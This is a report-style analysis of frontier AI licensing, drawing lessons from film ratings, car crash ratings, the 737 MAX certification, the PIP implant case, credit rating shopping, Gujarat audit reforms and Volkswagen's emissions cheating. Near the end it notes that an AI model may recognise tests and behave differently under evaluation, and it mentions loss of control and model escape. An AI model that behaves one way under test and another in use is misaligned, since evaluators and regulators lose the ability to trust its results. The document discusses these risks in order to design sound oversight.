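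In Australia, the owner of a classified film can have bonus scenes assessed separately for A$480, according to Australian Classification. This works because the scenes don't alter the film. But giving an AI model access to a web browser or a bank account changes what the whole system can do, so an evaluator would have to test the combination.

American film ratings also set no minimum standard for release. CARA will rate any film, however violent, and an NC-17 rating only keeps children out. Australia does set a minimum, because its board can refuse to classify a work, and the IARC tool refused 605 games in 2024–25. Australia's system is therefore a licence as well as a rating. An AI law could likewise block the release of models that fall below the safety requirement and sort the rest into tiers.

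Film boards mainly protect viewers, but some of their rules protect other people. Australia's classification code bars films that instruct people in crime or violence, and British video law requires the BBFC to consider the harm that viewers might do to society. These rules are the nearest equivalent in film rating to testing whether an AI model gives advice on weapons. They are only a small part of the boards' work, whereas protecting people other than the user is the main reason to license frontier models.

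That difference determines how many failures each system can tolerate. Cinemas sold R-rated tickets to 24% of the FTC's young testers but turned away the other 76%, which preserved most of the benefit. If ten people planning an attack apply for a restricted AI model, and the vetting independently stops each of them 76% of the time, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.76¹⁰, or about 94%. To have a 90% chance of stopping all ten, the company would have to catch each one about 99% of the time.

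## Other certification schemes: cars, aircraft, medical devices and credit ratings

A film board can do its job even if some children get into the wrong film, but one mistake in certifying an aircraft can kill hundreds of people. AI licensing is closer to the schemes for dangerous products in that respect. Several of those schemes have failed badly, often because of one design choice, such as who ran the tests or who paid for them.

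### Car safety: a legal minimum with grades above it

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own new cars meet the legal minimum safety standards, and no official approves a car before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys and tests a few models each year and can order a recall.

Above that minimum, NHTSA rates cars on frontal crashes, side crashes and resistance to rolling over. Each car gets one to five stars, and the rating must appear on a label at the point of sale, according to NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program*. A one-star car is still legal to sell. When the programme began in 1979, its frontal test ran at 35 miles per hour, 5 miles per hour faster than the crash test required by law, so the car had to absorb 36% more energy.

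Death rates alone can't show whether the ratings work, because careful drivers may choose safer cars. Head-on collisions between two rated cars give a fairer comparison, since both drivers are in the same crash. Kahane (1994) compared the government's scores with deaths in 396 such collisions, all with belted drivers. The IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, made a similar comparison for its own four-grade ratings. Drivers of vehicles in the two middle grades were about 45% less likely to die than drivers of the "poor" vehicles they hit.

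The ratings are less reliable in other cases. Insurance Journal (2007) reported on a study in which trucks with the worst rating had lower driver death rates, on average, than trucks with the best rating. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Association Between NCAP Ratings and Real-world Rear Seat Occupant Risk of Injury* found that star ratings for frontal crashes predicted injuries to people in the back seat, but star ratings for side crashes did not. Manufacturers can also tune belts and airbags to the one type of crash used in the test, although most severe injuries happen in slower crashes.

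### Aircraft: checks delegated to the manufacturer

A new airliner needs three kinds of approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), as Elias (2021) explains in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. A type certificate covers the design, a production certificate covers the manufacturing, and every finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. The FAA lets some of the manufacturer's employees do many of the checks on its behalf. Congress encouraged this arrangement, which is attractive because the people who know a new aircraft best usually work for the company building it.

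Boeing's 737 MAX, certified in March 2017, had new flight-control software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, based on readings from a single sensor. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, written by its Democratic staff, found that Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had kept important information from the agency. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. Four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, though no rule required Boeing to share the result.

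Commercial pressure made people less likely to speak up. In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. One of the FAA's representatives agreed to this. When Boeing surveyed these representatives in 2016, 39% of those who answered reported "undue pressure".

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. That is more worrying than if they had broken the rules, because it means a company could comply and still get a dangerous aircraft approved. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had just 47 employees, according to World of Aviation.

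A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each of these representatives directly, as AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”* reported. The law also bans putting undue pressure on them, and its text (U.S. Congress, *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*) has a section on disclosing safety-critical information. The watchdog still lists its recommendation to update the rule on adding new technology to an existing aircraft type as open. An AI regulator would face this problem constantly, since developers keep adding tools and training to models already on sale.

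The FAA has since found a useful way to test whether it can trust Boeing to issue airworthiness certificates. It stopped the company from issuing them for the MAX in 2019. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) reports that production quality was similar whoever issued the certificate, so on 20 July 2026 it let Boeing resume issuing them for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. But Boeing knew it was on probation, and the comparison covered only how the aircraft were built, whereas the problem with MCAS was in its design.

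### Breast implants: certifiers that compete for clients

In the European Union, private companies called notified bodies certify the riskier medical devices. A manufacturer chooses and pays its own notified body, and the certificate is valid throughout the EU. Notified bodies therefore compete for clients, and a strict one risks losing business to a lenient one.

The French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, to audit its quality system. In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had been filling its implants with industrial silicone. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany, had them removed. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the industrial silicone.

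In *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine medical devices or read business records. It had to act only once there was evidence that a device might not comply. An audit on those terms gives little protection against fraud, because the company controls what the auditor sees. The court said that certification exists to protect patients. But it left national courts to decide whether patients could sue the notified body, as Palmer and Campbell (2017) explain in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*.

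The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices now requires unannounced audits at least once every five years, and governments supervise the certifiers, called notified bodies, more closely. But the manufacturer still chooses and pays its certifier. The EU's AI Act also uses notified bodies for some high-risk systems, though not for frontier models, so certification of those systems could have the same weakness.

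### Credit ratings: grades paid for by the firm being graded

A credit rating estimates how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The company issuing a bond usually chooses and pays the rating agency. Financial rules have often barred certain investors from holding poorly rated bonds, so a high rating could work like a licence to sell to them.

Rating shopping means asking several agencies for a preliminary view and hiring the most generous. It inflates grades even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies make independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one grade. The highest of their three ratings will be about 0.85 of a grade too high on average. If the product is harder to judge and the standard deviation doubles, so does the inflation. AI evaluators would probably disagree more than bond analysts do, because their methods are less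 settled.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the official American inquiry found that 83% of the mortgage securities given Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Falling house prices explain part of this, so the figure doesn't prove that payment by issuers biased the ratings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarises two studies that provide stronger evidence. The first found that, within one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with new business. The second compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

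The main American reforms were modest. In 2008 the credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to be paid upfront, so that their fees no longer depended on giving a favourable rating. A later law limited the other services they could sell to the companies they rated. Under both reforms, issuers could still choose which agency rated them.

Duflo and colleagues tested a much bigger change, on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there hired their own auditors, sometimes for less than an honest audit would cost. The researchers took 473 factories and randomly put half under new rules:

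- The factory had to use an auditor assigned at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

Under the old rules, 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory met the standard. The new rules cut false passes by 80%, and pollution fell too, mostly at the dirtiest factories. The same auditors reported more honestly for factories under the new rules than for those under the old ones, so their incentives mattered more than their character. The experiment can't show which of the four changes had the most effect, because every factory under the new rules got all of them.

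### Volkswagen: a product that behaves differently under test

From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Regulators relied largely on laboratory tests that manufacturers ran under a published procedure, which made the tests easy for software to recognise.

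Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by putting portable equipment in cars and driving them. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year, despite regulators' questions and a voluntary recall. It admitted the truth in September 2015, only after American regulators had refused to approve its diesel cars for the next model year. In 2016 the company agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle American claims.

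The EU added road tests in 2017. At first it let new models emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, officially to allow for less precise measurement. Officials who introduce a realistic test may find that few existing products pass it, and then have to either loosen the limit or keep most products off the market.

| Scheme | Standard | Who tests | Who pays | Main sanction | Failure | Repair |
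|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US car safety | Legal minimum, plus one to five stars | Manufacturer for the minimum; government for the stars | Whoever runs the test | Recall | Ratings misleading for some trucks and crashes | Harder tests from the 2011 model year |
| US aircraft | FAA design and safety rules | Often the manufacturer's own staff, for the FAA | Largely the manufacturer | Grounding or loss of certificates | 737 MAX: 346 deaths | FAA approves delegated staff; pressure on them illegal |
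| EU medical devices | Legal safety requirements | Private certifier chosen by the manufacturer | Manufacturer | Loss of certificate | PIP: industrial silicone in implants | Unannounced audits and closer supervision |
| Credit ratings | Each agency's own scale | Private agency | Usually the issuer | Downgrade | Inflated grades before 2008 | Payment upfront; limits on other services |
| Diesel emissions | Legal limit on pollutants | Largely the manufacturer, with official checks | Largely the manufacturer | Refused approval, fines and buybacks | Volkswagen: clean only in the laboratory | Road tests |

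### What carries over to AI

A minimum standard with grades above it would suit AI well for dangers that customers care about. For example, every licensed agent might have to meet a minimum standard for data leaks, while a public score showed which ones did better. Star ratings for cars mostly describe how well a car protects the people inside it, so buyers have a selfish reason to look at them. Buyers have little reason to pay for protection against catastrophic misuse, so the minimum standard should cover it.

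Randomly assigning auditors is the best-supported remedy. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop AI companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and they urge research into other ways of paying for audits. Gujarat's method would go further and be affordable. If a regulator commissioned 20 audits of AI models a year at $1 million each and repeated a random 20% of them, the repeats would cost $4 million a year, which a levy on developers could easily cover.

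The Volkswagen case is a reason to test models under real conditions. An evaluator could open ordinary customer accounts on the developer's public service, without telling the developer which ones, and mix its tests into normal-looking work. The developer could not then give inspectors a specially prepared version. This would help less against a model that had learned to recognise tests, because an artificial request might still look artificial. Such a model may change its behaviour under test without anyone at the company intending it, unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers deliberately wrote to do so.

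Liability would give private certifiers a reason to be strict, but only if the penalties are large. Suppose an auditor that fails a developer will lose $5 million in future fees, and a false pass has a 20% chance of discovery. The penalty for a false pass must then be at least $25 million to offset the lost fees. Few specialist audit firms could afford that without insurance, and none could compensate the victims of a $1 billion disaster. Assigning auditors at random is cheaper, because an auditor would then lose much less in future fees by failing a developer.

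A power to recall would work unusually well for models on a developer's own servers. Car owners ignore many recall notices, but a developer can withdraw a hosted model from everyone within minutes, as Anthropic did in June. A recall would do little about models whose weights have been published. Before ordering a recall, regulators also need to know that something is wrong. As Elias describes, American airlines and repair stations must report serious failures to the FAA, which looks for patterns and can order a repair to every aircraft of a type.

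### What does not carry over

Accident records can eventually show whether a car rating or an aircraft rule works, but AI catastrophes are too rare to test a licensing rule the same way. By the formula used earlier for clean test runs, it would take 3/0.002 = 1,500 developer-years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that a developer's yearly chance of causing one is below 0.2%, or 300 years with five developers. Reports of near misses would accumulate much faster, but regulators would have to guess how often a near miss becomes a catastrophe.

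AI models also change too quickly for the usual certification methods. The 737 MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft first certified in 1967, and a type certificate normally never expires. The FAA used eight months of data to decide that Boeing could issue certificates again. A frontier model may have a successor within eight months, so its approval would have to expire much sooner than an aircraft's.

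Some of these fixes require more independent experts than currently exist. If only three firms are qualified to audit a developer and two already advise it, random assignment has only one firm to choose from. Brundage and colleagues suggest that smaller specialists could form consortia, and that a formal accreditation programme would help the profession grow. Until it does, a regulator would probably have to rely partly on developers' own staff, as the FAA does with aircraft manufacturers. It should then ask for the test results themselves, including those the company considered unimportant.

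### Approval modelled on aviation, medicines or nuclear power

Anthropic proposes to regulate frontier AI much as the FAA regulates aircraft. A third party would test models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release. The greatest strength of aviation regulation is that the FAA can order a repair or ground a fleet after approving an aircraft. Its weakness is that the FAA depends on the manufacturer's knowledge, and the 737 MAX shows how much damage that can do when the agency has few experts of its own.

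Mark and Scher also consider drug approval and nuclear licensing as models. Medicines go through laboratory work and then trials in people before an agency reviews them for sale, and monitoring continues afterwards. An AI regulator could similarly approve a model for a few hundred vetted users at first, then for more. That would reveal common faults, such as bad medical advice, while few people could be hurt. It would reveal little about whether the model helps users build weapons, because nobody can ethically run a trial to see how many succeed. Anthropic says a drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through the process, and Mark and Scher warn that even ordinary agency procedure may be too slow for AI.

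Nuclear regulation separates permission to build a reactor from permission to run it, and requires features that limit an accident. Mark and Scher see an equivalent to these features in keeping AI systems off outside networks and preventing the theft or escape of a model. Nuclear regulation fits a licence to train better than either of the other regulatory models, because the regulator can inspect a data centre before an AI model exists. But engineers can predict the behaviour of a reactor or a building far better than that of an AI model. Nuclear licensing can also contribute to stagnation. The United States approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, though high costs and weak demand were also to blame. Anthropic would reserve controls that strict for AI that resembles nuclear weapons material more than an aircraft.

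None of these agencies offers a complete template, but a legislature can borrow from each. Nuclear-style inspection suits the training site, staged release suits the hosted product, and aviation-style reporting and recall suit the period after release.

### Government-licensed private regulators

Anthropic's proposal leaves open whether the testing would be done by a government agency or through a "regulatory market", in which the government authorises and inspects private organisations that evaluate models against set standards. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield set out a version of this idea in 2019. In their version, developers would have to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator, and the government would judge those regulators by results.

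Private regulators could pay enough to hire people from AI companies, and could replace an outdated test without waiting for a new rule. But if developers can choose their regulator, regulators may compete by being lenient. Europe's medical device certifiers and the credit rating agencies had the same flaw, and they also had official recognition. Government inspection of the regulators is supposed to prevent this, but inspectors would struggle to tell which regulators prevent catastrophes, because a lenient one will have a clean record until a catastrophe happens.

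A safer version would let private regulators compete for the government's licence but not for clients. The government would assign each developer a regulator, set the fee, repeat some of the tests and pay more for accurate work. Repeating a test can show that a regulator reported it honestly, but not that it was the right test, so the government would need to control the most important tests itself. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) describes how American bank stress tests work partly this way. Before the 2008 crisis, banks invented their own recession scenarios. Afterwards, the Federal Reserve set common scenarios, which banks ran through their own models.

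The government must also be able to revoke a private regulator's licence. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, four firms audited most large American companies, and losing another would have left many of those companies with almost no choice of auditor. A market of two or three AI regulators would be even more fragile. If officials closed one, the developers it oversaw would quickly need someone else to examine their models, so the government would have to keep enough evaluators of its own to take over.
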